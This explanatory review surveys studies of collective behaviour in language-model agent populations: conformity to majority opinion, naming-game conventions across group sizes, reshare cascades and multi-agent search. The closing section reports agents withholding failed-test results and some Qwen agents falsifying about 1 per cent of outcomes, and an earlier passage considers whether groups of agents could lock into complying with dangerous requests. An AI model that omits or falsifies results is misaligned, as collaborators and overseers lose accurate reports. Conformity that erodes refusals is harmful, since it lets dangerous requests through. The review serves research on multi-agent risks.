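In Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo calls the letter experiment "deliberately minimal" and expects that goals or rewards would make coordination easier. Memory might not, because agents that can see their last answer could stick to it. The agents in this experiment never see theirs, so these groups may be easier to sway than groups of agents that keep a record of what they said.

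Agents that argue at length behave differently. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents exchange arguments for five rounds on 12 topics, with opinions on a five-point scale. In most of the six models, the model's own view of the topic influenced opinions more than the other agent did, and opinions usually approached that view after a single round. Such a pair would be unlikely to lock into an opinion against the model's bias, but it also has no majority to follow.

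Results are similar when agents see only part of the group. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* placed agents on a grid, where each saw four neighbours and answered yes or no. Bias far outweighed the neighbours' influence in all three small models. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, the fitted values imply that an agent whose four neighbours all answer no will still answer yes about 94 per cent of the time. In the notation used here, its β is about 1.4 and its bias about 2. Because h_c is always below 1, a group with this bias could not be bistable at any level of conformity, and its agreement provides little more information than one agent's answer.

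That grid used "yes" and "no", which were left out of the letter experiment because of their strong bias, and Llama 3.1 8B agents also failed to lock on the gender pair when they could all see each other. The result may therefore depend more on the model and the labels than on the number of neighbours. Still, the Curie-Weiss equations assume that every agent responds to the same average, so the boundary could move when agents see different parts of the group.

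Two experiments found no capture by a stubborn minority when opinions could change by degrees. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10 per cent of the agents stubborn moved the average opinion by at most 0.15. It did prevent agreement, and groups run by a Llama model went from always reaching consensus to never reaching it. But 10 per cent is below the tipping point for most values of β, so the theory would also seldom predict a capture with so few stubborn agents.

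*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) raised the share of stubborn agents to 40 per cent, and the majority's average opinion still shifted smoothly. Its agents update their beliefs by a rule that provably cannot produce a tipping point, so the smooth shift was built into the design. An operator might want that, but the result is not evidence of how language models behave without such a rule.

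Interaction can also strengthen a bias instead of overriding it. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied much the same equations to small debating groups. When the temperature was low, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents building stock portfolios together agreed within a round or two on holdings concentrated in the United States, and their returns suffered. Groups at higher temperatures were less susceptible to this bias.

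In groups of three to ten agents, the transition is a gradual crossover, as the theory predicts for small numbers. Okawa found that mixing models or temperatures weakened the biased consensus. Mixing models is a limited remedy, because most of the nine models in the opinion-pair experiment leaned the same way on most subjects. In Okawa's debates, the fitted majority force was negative for several GPT models, meaning that they tended to move away from the majority, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had followed the majority strongly in the letter experiment. A value of β measured for one model and prompt should therefore not be applied to another.

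The opinion-pair experiment also limited its models' reasoning, switching it off in the Qwen and Gemini models and setting it to the minimum in GPT-5 mini. Newer models still conform, though. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) put the same question to frontier models many times, with and without a made-up consensus, and found that the consensus shifted their answers. Nobody appears to have placed current models on the map of β and h.

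### What "misaligned" means here

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite opinion to the one it would reach if it started evenly split. By this definition, a group that leans towards coffee and settles on tea is misaligned, while a group that leans towards a harmful policy and adopts it is not. The share of pairs in the bistable region, 60 per cent, therefore measures how often a group can be turned against its own leaning, not how often groups of agents would do harm.

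The paper goes beyond what its experiments tested when it describes these populations as individually aligned agents that pass standard safety evaluations. The bias h comes from prompts that list other agents' opinions, and the agents only had to name an opinion, not refuse or carry out a dangerous request.

Models are heavily trained to refuse such requests, so their bias is probably large, perhaps large enough to put them outside the bistable region, as with renewable energy. But by the formula for h_c, if β is 4, agents that refuse 98 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split could still lock into complying. To find out, someone would have to measure β and h directly for refusals, using a list of agents that have already complied.

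## How group size changes the conventions agents settle on

In the experiments behind the map of β and h, every agent saw the whole group's opinions. Agents in the naming game meet in pairs, and each knows only its own recent meetings. Groups still agree on a common answer, and which answer they choose can depend on the size of the group.

### The naming game

Researchers use the naming game to study how people come to share arbitrary conventions, such as a word for an object. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play it, in work that *Science Advances* published in 2025. Their program repeats four steps:

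1. It picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a list, without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list every time.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds both choices and the result to its memory, which holds its last five meetings.

Agents start with empty memories. The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a group, so an agent has a reason to match its partner but not to seek wider agreement.

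In the main experiment, 24 agents chose among ten letters. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. With every model, all the agents in a group eventually gave the same letter. This took at most 15 population rounds, except with Llama 2, the oldest model. (A population round has as many meetings as there are agents, so each agent takes part in two on average.) Groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24.

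Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, although any letter would have worked equally well, and the favourites differed between models. Individual preference explains part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most started with A, and the group always settled on A. But when the list had ten letters and no A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference in their first choices, and their groups still favoured certain letters.

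### A preference that appears at the third meeting

To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. For their second choice, they almost always kept a letter that had matched and switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch. These second choices were still about even when averaged over the possible first meetings. At the third choice, M's share rose to 56.3 per cent.

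Much of the difference came from agents that had failed to match twice. Agents that had played M and then Q, mismatching both times, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, agents that had mismatched with Q and then M would choose Q just as often, but they did so only 45 per cent of the time. Each extra M then enters a partner's memory and makes further Ms more likely.

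The agents were unbiased only when tested in isolation. A single agent shows the bias when its prompt includes two past meetings, and agents in a population acquire such memories by interacting.

The favoured letter was also harder to replace. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had agreed on one letter and added stubborn agents that always used the other. The share of stubborn agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on the disfavoured letter abandoned it without any stubborn agents.

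### Biases that interaction amplifies, creates or reverses

The same three researchers, with Ashery now publishing as Flint, then worked with a fourth to vary group size systematically. Their paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026.

Querying a model at every meeting would have made large populations far too expensive to simulate. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can be in only 1,365 memory states (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024, because each remembered meeting has four possible outcomes). Flint and colleagues put each state into a prompt, recorded the probability of each word, and let simulated agents draw from these probabilities. They checked 64 states against actual replies from Phi-4, a Microsoft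 model, and found significant differences in four, when chance would produce about three. Whole groups run directly on the models also behaved much like the simulated ones.

They tested four models on eleven pairs of words with social meanings, such as "man" and "woman", running groups of 24 agents 1,000 times for each model and word pair. Interaction could amplify a preference that individual agents already had, create one among neutral agents, or reverse one, so that the group settled on the word its members had initially disfavoured. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same leaning, but Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 groups tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups tended to settle on "his".

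In the classic version of the game, where each agent has a fixed bias, interaction only amplifies that bias. Among language models, interaction can also create or reverse a bias, because a model's preference changes with what it remembers. Flint and colleagues call all three effects "collective misalignment", by which they mean a gap between individual preferences and the group's choice, not a departure from human values.

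The effect of size was far from proportional:

| Model | Word pair | What happens as the group grows |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | short, tall | The same word always wins, even with only 2 agents |
| Llama 3.1 | straight, gay | Single agents lean towards "straight", but groups of 6 or more favour "gay" |
| GPT-4o | White, African | "African" wins 63, 72, 98 and finally 100 per cent of runs at four increasing sizes |
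| Qwen QwQ-32B | Black, White | Either word can win until the group has about 10,000 agents |
| Llama 3.1 | old, young | Large groups often fail to agree |

Testing a single Llama agent, or a group of four, would therefore have given the wrong direction for the "straight" and "gay" result. In the university's announcement of the study, written by Quadir, Baronchelli recommends testing a range of group sizes because the type of behaviour can change as group size changes.

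The study's simulations of up to a million agents use only the measured responses of single agents to different memories. This is evidence against the same announcement's claim that no amount of testing single agents will reveal such outcomes, though the claim is true of isolated tests.

The agents in these simulations exchange only words from the list. In a smaller experiment, agents also gave each other short reasons for their choices. Biases still appeared among neutral agents and grew with group size, but it is not yet known whether reversals also occur under these conditions.

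### Why the starting point decides in large groups

In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most of the agents' memories, and the group agrees on it within a few rounds. In a medium-sized group, luck competes with the agents' systematic tendency to favour one word, so some runs reach agreement quickly and others stay mixed for a long time. In a very large group, the effects of luck cancel out, and only the systematic tendency affects the outcome.

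Flint and colleagues describe this limit with a mean-field equation, which replaces an agent's particular partners by the population's average:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term represents agents leaving state k, and the sum represents agents arriving. The equation has no random term, so the same starting shares always lead to the same outcome. Above a critical group size, which differed for each model and word pair, every simulation that reached agreement settled on the same word, as the equation predicts.

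More than one outcome is still possible. Large groups always started from the same place because all the simulations began with empty memories. In the equation, a group can agree on either word, and Flint and colleagues calculated whether it would return to each of these states after a small disturbance. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, both states were stable for all eleven pairs. A large group run by either model should therefore settle on the disfavoured word if enough of its members start with memories of it.

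With Llama 3.1, by contrast, only one of the two agreed states was stable for six pairs, so a group should drift away from the other state on its own, as the Llama 3.1 groups did in the game with letters. For "less" and "more", neither state was stable, which explains why large groups kept using both words.

The convention a small group settles on depends on chance, whereas in a large group it depends on what the agents remember at the start. An operator with eight agents can repeat the trial many times to see how often each outcome occurs. With many thousands of agents, repeats from the same start would give the same result, so the operator would learn more by varying the agents' initial memories.

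### Agreement by chance alone

Agents can come to agree even when they have no preference between labels and no reward for matching. Tanaka (2026) uses a simple model to explain how in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*. Each agent holds a probability for every label. At each step, one agent draws a label from its probabilities and says it, and a listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label.

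Suppose ten agents are each equally likely to say A or B, and α is 0.2. The first speaker happens to say A. The listener now favours A by 60 to 40, which moves the group's average to 51 to 49, and if that listener speaks next, it will probably say A too. The first speaker was just as likely to say B, which would have moved the group equally far towards B. Tanaka calls this process *memetic drift*, by analogy with the spread of genes that confer no advantage. If agents transmitted their full probabilities instead of a single label, they would all stay undecided.

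To measure agreement, Tanaka squares the group's average probability for each label and adds up the squares. For two labels, this number U is 0.5 at an even split and 1 at full agreement. If all agents start undecided between K labels, the first message raises U on average by

ΔU = (α²/N²)(1 − 1/K)

For the ten agents above, this gives an increase of 0.04/100 × 0.5 = 0.0002, which matches 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002. With 100 agents, the increase is a hundred times smaller. The number of messages needed for agreement therefore grows with the square of the group size, and the number per agent grows in proportion to group size.

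Groups of 2 to 32 agents run by GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to both predictions when they chose among three nonsense labels. The evidence is fairly thin, with five runs at each size. The average times to agreement also leave out runs in which the group had not agreed by the end, which makes slow groups look faster than they are.

Ashery and colleagues, by contrast, found that groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24. Their agents probably did not have to rely on drift, because agents that reliably switch after a mismatch strengthen whichever letter is ahead. In Tanaka's theory, too, any lead tends to grow by itself if agents choose the likelier label more often than their probabilities warrant, as they do at low temperature.

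The theory also shows how a tiny bias takes over as a group grows. Let s be the strength of a bias in what speakers say, measured so that an undecided speaker's odds of choosing the favoured label are eˢ to 1. Starting from an even split between two labels, the probability that the favoured one wins is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−Ns/α))

If α is 0.2 and s is 0.01, an undecided agent picks the favoured label 50.25 per cent of the time. That label wins about 60 per cent of runs with 8 agents, 73 per cent with 20 and more than 99 per cent with 100. A test of a single agent in isolation would need about 40,000 queries just to bring its standard error down to the size of this bias. So finding no significant preference in single agents is weak evidence that a large group will have none. In Tanaka's experiment with GPT-4o and the labels "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied between runs with 8 agents,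 but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

By this formula, the outcome gradually goes from unpredictable to nearly certain as the group grows. The size at which all runs seem to end the same way therefore depends partly on the number of runs. In the example, the disfavoured label would still win about once in 1,000 runs with 138 agents, and once in 100,000 with 230. Some of the critical sizes in the word-pair simulations may also mark gradual changes rather than sharp thresholds.

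Tanaka concludes that agreement among agents does not by itself show that they reasoned their way to an answer, since they may have copied an early choice made by chance.

### Small groups that cross a predicted border

In theory, some naming games have a boundary between a phase in which the group agrees and one in which several names persist. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) looked for this boundary in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, using a version where each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker says a word from its list, and the listener's language model answers yes or no. After a yes, both agents delete every other word. After a no, the listener adds the word if it is new.

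Two probabilities describe the listener: π is the chance of a yes to a word already on its list, and φ is the chance of a yes to an unfamiliar one. Suppose only words A and B are left. Let u be the share of agents that know only A minus the share that know only B, and let z be the share that know both. In an infinitely large group,

du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u

A lead grows if 3π − 2φ is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. For Mistral 7B, π was close to 1 and φ was close to 0, which puts the expression near 3, so groups should agree. For Phi-3 14B, π fell from 0.75 at the lowest temperature to 0.30 at the highest, while φ stayed near zero. At the highest temperature, the expression was therefore about 0.9, which should have been just low enough for a lead to shrink.

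Yet Phi-3 groups at the highest temperature agreed on one word. De Nobili and colleagues point out that the border is sharp only for infinitely many agents, while they tested between 50 and 150, and that the two probabilities change during a run. In a small group, fluctuations can eliminate a word even when the average tendency is to keep it, and once the word has gone from every list it cannot return.

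At the lowest temperature, where the formula predicts agreement, groups of 150 Phi-3 agents were so slow to agree that they were typically still using several words after 90,000 meetings. Agents accumulated more than 30 words each, while the formula assumes two. An observer with limited time could easily have mistaken these groups for permanently divided ones.

The wording of the question may also have lowered π. The prompt lists the agent's words and asks whether to add the new one, so an agent that already has the word could sensibly say no. De Nobili and colleagues did not test other wordings.

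### When groups split into local conventions

In all these games, any agent can meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, restricted who meets whom. They placed 16 agents run by Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks and had them choose among ten letters, with the same rewards as before. Every agent had three contacts, so only the arrangement of contacts differed between networks. Four networks, which they call decentralised, had short paths between agents and little clustering. The four centralised ones had longer paths or tight clusters.

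They also gave the agents memories of 2, 5 or 10 meetings, and ran each combination 18 times for 1,600 meetings.

| Network | Meetings remembered | Meetings until the group settles | Matches in the last 50 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

A group counts as settled here once the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, even if that level is above one. Longer memory delayed settling in decentralised networks but sped it up in centralised ones, because clusters in the centralised networks soon fixed on separate local conventions. Longer memory also left more letters in use at the end in both types of network, and centralised networks kept more than decentralised ones.

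The agents' choices fitted a simple rule of playing whichever letter their partners had played most often in the meetings they remembered. Within a cluster, a longer memory fills up with the local letter and reinforces it. Agents that link different parts of a network remember conflicting letters, and they matched their partners less often than other agents in the same network did. An operator who monitored only whether pairs of agents coordinated could miss the split between local conventions, because most meetings are between agents that share one.

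These divisions may not be permanent. Each agent took part in about 200 meetings, and local conventions might still merge in a longer run. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also showed other models 240 situations from the game to check whether they would respond like Gemini. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini chose the same letter as Gemini in about 95 per cent of them. The remaining differences could still affect which convention a group settles on, because in the game with Q and M, a modest asymmetry in how agents responded to their memories was enough to decide which letter the group preferred.

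## How the number of contacts changes what spreads and what gets solved

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert varied the arrangement of contacts but not the interaction range, since every agent in their networks had three contacts. Two experiments from 2026 vary the number of contacts, one with posts that spread from agent to agent and the other with agents that search for an answer together. They are the closest anyone has come to repeating, with language models, Couzin and colleagues' widening of the alignment radius in simulated fish.

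### How agents respond to what their contacts share

Baumann and Starnini simulated 1,000 agents run by Mistral 7B, a small open model. A few agents chosen at random, called the *seed*, share a post at the start. Any other agent sees the post only after at least one of its contacts (the accounts it follows) has shared it. The prompt then describes the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, states how many of its contacts support the post, and asks whether it will reshare. An agent that declines is asked again whenever more of its contacts have shared the post. Agents have no memory and cannot withdraw a post, and the cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers.

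The function f(m, k) is the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. When agents were shown that 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, this probability was at most 0.01. When they were shown that 20 of 100 had, it was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The fraction is one fifth in both cases, so these agents do not respond to the fraction alone.

The agents needed more of their contacts to share first when they had more contacts, whereas starlings seem to respond to a fixed number. With 20 contacts, an agent became more likely than not to share once 28 to 34 per cent of them had, which is about six or seven accounts. With 152 contacts, it took 8 to 12 per cent, or 12 to 18 accounts. The number needed therefore rose two- or threefold while the number of contacts rose almost eightfold. Evidence on people is mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite *Local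 cascades induced global contagion*, in which the fraction of a Skype user's contacts who had to adopt a service before the user did appeared not to depend on how many contacts the user had. They also note that well-connected Twitter users are less likely to share any given message, because more messages compete for their attention.

The four posts were short political statements, and the agents were connected in three kinds of network. Two had links placed at random, one averaging two contacts per agent and the other five. The third averaged about six, though most of its agents had three to five and the largest hub in any of the simulated networks had 155. The table gives the seed needed for a post to reach half the population, calculated from the measured responses.

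| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Seed needed, 2 contacts on average | Seed needed, 5 contacts on average | Seed needed, network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 2% | More than 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

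Increasing each agent's contacts from two to five made the first three posts easier to spread and the last one, the gun post, harder. An operator who tried to slow the gun post by giving every agent more contacts would also have helped the other three spread.

The classic theory of cascades explains the exception. In the threshold model of the sociologist Duncan Watts, an agent shares a post once a certain fraction of its contacts have. *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains that Watts called an agent *vulnerable* if a single sharing contact is enough, which requires a threshold of at most 1/k for an agent with k contacts. Agents with few contacts are more likely to be vulnerable, because one contact is a large fraction of two or three. But if agents have too few contacts, the network splits into disconnected pieces, and a post cannot spread from one to another. In random networks,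 large cascades started by a few agents therefore occur only when the average number of contacts is between a lower and an upper limit, according to *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks*.

On the sparsest network, each new sharer of the gun post triggers an average of 0.79 further sharers that need no other encouragement. If that average were above 1, even a tiny seed would spread. For the other posts it is between 0.03 and 0.33, so they need a larger seed, and agents with several sharing contacts, to spread.

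### From single decisions to a tipping point

An agent may face several decisions during a cascade, so f(m, k) is not yet the probability that it has shared by the time m of its contacts have. That probability is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

F_eff(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

A hypothetical agent with three contacts shares with probability 0.2 when one of them has shared, 0.5 when two have and 0.9 when all three have. The probability that it declines the first two times is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so F_eff is 0.6 once two contacts have shared. Once all three have, F_eff is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.96. Repeated chances matter most for agents with many contacts. For example, twenty chances at 5 per cent each give a 64 per cent probability of sharing.

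To get from F_eff to sharing in the whole population, Baumann and Starnini use an existing mean-field theory. It defines q as the probability that an agent reached by following a random link ends up sharing. The agent shares if it belongs to the seed or if its other contacts persuade it. Each of those contacts is also at the end of a link, so each shares with the same probability q. The value of q assumed for the contacts must therefore equal the value calculated for the agent. The calculation starts at q = 0 and repeats with each new value until q stops changing. It assumes that the network has few short loops, so that an agent's contacts influence it independently.

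A second invented example shows how a tipping point arises. Suppose every agent has exactly four contacts and always shares once two of them have shared.

| Seed | Final share of the population | Links eventually affected by one extra sharing link |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 4 |
| 11% | 30% | 14 |
| 12% | 100% | Not applicable |

The tipping point is a seed of one ninth, or 11.1 per cent. Below it, the calculation settles at a small value of q. As the seed grows, this stable value rises towards a second, unstable one, much as the states of the opinion groups did on the map of β and h. At 11.1 per cent the two values merge and disappear, and the cascade reaches everyone.

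The last column shows why forecasts are least reliable near a tipping point. With a seed of 10 per cent, each extra sharing link leads on average to 0.75 more, which lead to 0.75² more, and so on, for a total of 4 including the first. With a seed of 11 per cent, each link leads to 0.93 more, and the total is about 14. A small error in the measured response is multiplied by the same total, so its effect on the forecast more than triples between 10 and 11 per cent and grows without limit as the seed approaches the tipping point.

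In the simulations with real language models, the final share of most posts jumped abruptly as the seed grew on the two denser networks. On the sparsest network, only the gun post jumped, from a seed of about 1.6 per cent to a final share of 73 per cent. The final shares of the other three posts rose smoothly with the seed. Near a jump, a post spread widely in some runs but not in others with the same seed size. Runs with the simulated fish split in a similar way at 3.1 body lengths.

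### Forecasts that ignore the number of contacts

The forecasts from f(m, k) closely matched the full simulations, including their tipping points. Baumann and Starnini point out that this is expected, because the agents see only the post, m and k, and the measurement used the same prompts. Their more informative result is that the forecast fails badly if it leaves out k.

In the first forecast, every agent responded in the same way to the fraction of its contacts that had shared a post. This response was the average of the measured responses over all the numbers of contacts that occur in the network. On the network with hubs, the forecast final share was wrong by 15 to 36 percentage points, averaged over seeds from 0.5 to 30 per cent. Every post was forecast to take over the population from a seed of 1 per cent or less, but the true tipping points were between 4 and 13 per cent. Agents with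 ten or more contacts are easily persuaded when a small fraction of those contacts have shared. They made up 11 per cent of the population but accounted for 94 per cent of the average, because it gave each number of contacts equal weight.

Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts reduced the typical error from 14 points to 9, and weighting it by how often a cascade reaches those agents reduced it to 8. Both weightings made the forecast worse in three of the twelve combinations of post and network.

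Other forecasts gave every agent the response measured with 155 contacts, as someone might after testing agents only in one large group. Forecasts that assumed agents respond to the fraction as that agent did had every post sweeping every network from a seed of half a per cent, while those that assumed agents respond to the number had hardly anything spreading. Actual spread was in between. These forecasts failed even on networks where every agent had the same number of contacts, with errors of 16 to 66 points when each agent had 6 to 12.

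The error of the averaged response, by contrast, vanishes when all agents have the same number of contacts. It grows as contacts become more unequally distributed, even if the mean stays the same. However, the network alone does not provide enough information to calculate a correction factor. On the random network with five contacts, three posts had responses that depended on k to almost the same degree, yet their errors were 4, 7 and 11 points. The errors differed because the responses deviated from the average at different places, and a cascade passes through only some of those places. Measuring the full response took about two million queries per post, and the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

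The police post spread slightly earlier in the full simulations than its measured response predicts, and on the two random networks it came closer to the forecast from the averaged response. That should not happen with identical prompts, and Baumann and Starnini report the discrepancy without explaining it. Oddly, if the model avoided taking a position five times in a row, the program drew yes or no at random, so a post that the model would not judge could still spread. These results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. The prompt also equates sharing with support, and a platform that displayed the number of sharers differently, or not at all, might have different tipping points.

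### Enough contacts to be right, few enough to contain an error

Contacts also let agents check one another's answers, so agents should have a minimum number of them. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) combines this minimum with a maximum that limits the spread of a false claim.

For the lower limit on contacts, suppose each agent has a 65 per cent chance of being right and takes a majority vote among itself and its contacts. If their errors are independent, it needs 16 contacts to be right 90 per cent of the time. For the upper limit, suppose an agent repeating a false claim exposes each contact to it τ times on average before someone corrects the agent, and let q now be the probability that an exposed contact adopts the claim. An agent with k contacts then creates qτk new believers on average, and the number of believers grows if this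 exceeds 1. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, the upper limit is 25 contacts, so 16 to 24 contacts satisfy both conditions. With q = 2/3, the upper limit falls to 12.5, which is below the 16 needed for accuracy, so no number of contacts satisfies both.

The limit is much less sharp in a small group. In simulations of 32 agents with q = 1/3, the chance that a false claim reached at least seven of them rose from 5 per cent with 16 contacts to 20 per cent with 30, although the theoretical limit lies between those two numbers of contacts.

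The upper limit also assumes that a sender reaches every contact as strongly as before when it gains new ones. If it instead divides a fixed total among its contacts, k cancels out of the formula, and adding contacts no longer changes whether a new error starts to multiply. For software agents this is a design choice: the assumption holds for an agent that broadcasts every message to all its contacts, but not for one limited to ten messages an hour.

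Niu and colleagues tested six agents running on xAI's grok-4.3 with invented yes-or-no problems. With two, four and five contacts, an agent given a false claim convinced an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of them, which is a third each time. The prompt gave a reliability score for each source, and the model followed the higher score in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents had private information with a lower score than the false report, so on average a third of contacts accepted the false report. The test confirms that the arithmetic works for agents that follow such a rule, but it doesn't measure how readily they would believe each other without displayed scores.

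### Searching for an answer together

In these cascades, agents send each other requests to agree. Agents that share a search send each other test results, and wrong ideas can keep accumulating in the group if the agents have too few contacts. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, calculated how many contacts are enough to prevent this. An *absorbing state* is one that a system cannot leave once it enters, and in this case it is the state in which no wrong ideas are left.

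The simplest task has eight components, each with two possible values, and a hidden combination that fixes four of them. There are 16 single guesses, such as "component 5 has value A". A *candidate* is a set of guesses. Each round, every surviving candidate branches into two by adding one more guess. Each agent also tests one guess per round and reports the result to d other agents. If the guess is wrong, everyone who hears the result can discard all candidates that contain it.

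Branching multiplies the wrong candidates, and reports prune them. From one round to the next, their number changes by a factor of about

r = b(1 − mq)^d

where b is the number of branches, m the number of tests per agent, and q this time the probability that one reported result eliminates a given wrong candidate. A candidate that contains t of the 16 possible guesses has a t/16 chance of containing the one just tested. With five contacts, the factors for the three rounds of branching are 1.45, 1.03 and 0.71. Their product is 1.05, so the wrong candidates increase slightly. With six contacts, the factors are 1.36, 0.90 and 0.58, and their product is 0.70. The *critical communication degree*, d_c, is the number of contacts at which the product equals 1.

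This formula gives d_c = 5.1 for the simple task. A simplified version, d_c ≈ 2L ln b/(mT), where L is the number of possible guesses and T is the number of guesses in the full answer, gives 5.5. The paper's results table lists 6.10, with no explanation for the difference. The gap is small compared with the gaps between language models, but it is large enough to make a half-contact difference between a model and the theory meaningless.

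How the critical number behaves depends on the type of task:

| Type | Example | What one failed test rules out | Contacts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | Guessing a password | Only that guess | No threshold, since wrong candidates cannot multiply |
| Chain | Following pointers that each reveal the next | Nothing ahead of the current step | No number helps if there are too few rounds |
| Hierarchical | Tracing a fault to one component | Everything on that branch | More for deeper searches |
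| Factorizable | Finding a combination of settings | Every candidate that contains the guess | Fewer for deeper searches |

The last two rows go in opposite directions because making a task deeper reduces overlap in a hierarchical search and increases it in a factorizable one. In a hierarchical search, agents spread out over more branches, and a result from one branch becomes useless to agents on another. In a factorizable search, the candidates get longer, so each failed test is more likely to overlap with one of them. An operator who made a task deeper would need to know which kind it was before deciding whether to add or remove contacts. Zheng and colleagues ran experiments only on factorizable tasks, so the contrast is still theoretical.

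The experiments used groups of 40 agents and three tasks: the simple one, finding the combination of settings that makes an aircraft collision-avoidance program fail, and working out which four of 16 possible forces act on a moving object. Agents that followed fixed rules matched the theory well. The match was worst on the physics task, where these agents needed on average 17 per cent more contacts than predicted.

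The transition is gradual in short searches and sharp only in long ones, just as the transition in the flocking models is sharp only in large groups. In simulations of the simple task with 80 rule-based agents, the chance of success rose over a wide range of contact numbers when the answer had three parts, and over a much narrower range when it had more.

### What language-model agents leave out

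Zheng and colleagues then replaced the rules with language models, which chose what to test and what to discard. In one condition, the program sent all of each agent's results to its contacts. In another, the agents decided what to report and to whom, and the prompt allowed them to withhold or falsify results.

| Model | Simple task, automatic | Simple task, free | Collision program, automatic | Collision program, free | Physics, automatic | Physics, free |
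|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6.1 | – | 10.9 | – | 6.1 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.9 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 8.5 |

With automatic reporting, the language models came fairly close to the theory on the first two tasks. With free reporting, Qwen3.5-9B needed more than twice as many contacts in every task, and about three quarters of the group in the collision task.

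The Qwen models misreported about 1 per cent of outcomes and GPT-6 Luna misreported none, but the agents left results out, especially failed tests, which account for most of the pruning. When working for the team, Qwen3.5-9B shared 36 per cent of its negative findings, Qwen3.5-4B 52 per cent and GPT-6 Luna 84 per cent. In the formula, halving the share of results that arrive roughly doubles the number of contacts needed, which is about what happened to Qwen3.5-4B on the simple task. Telling agents to maximise their own performance instead of the team's made little further difference, so competition does not seem to explain the omissions.

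In flocking models, every fish within range is visible to its neighbours. Agents may not report to all their contacts, so an agent with 16 contacts may in effect have six. An operator who counted links would overestimate how far information travels. Automating the reports may fix this without changing the network.

When GPT-6 Luna used more reasoning effort, the critical number usually rose because the agents converged on the same promising tests. In the collision task, the average number of different guesses they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3. Each agent's choice was sensible by itself, but its contacts learned little from a result they already had. Yet agents that reasoned more were at least as likely to complete the search. The critical number measures whether wrong candidates multiply, and a group can find the answer while many of its members still hold wrong ones, so it is a poor substitute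 for measuring success.

The estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. Zheng and colleagues tested only 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 contacts, on six versions of each task, and drew straight lines between the results. A value of 6.6 therefore lies on the line between the results for 0 and 8 contacts.

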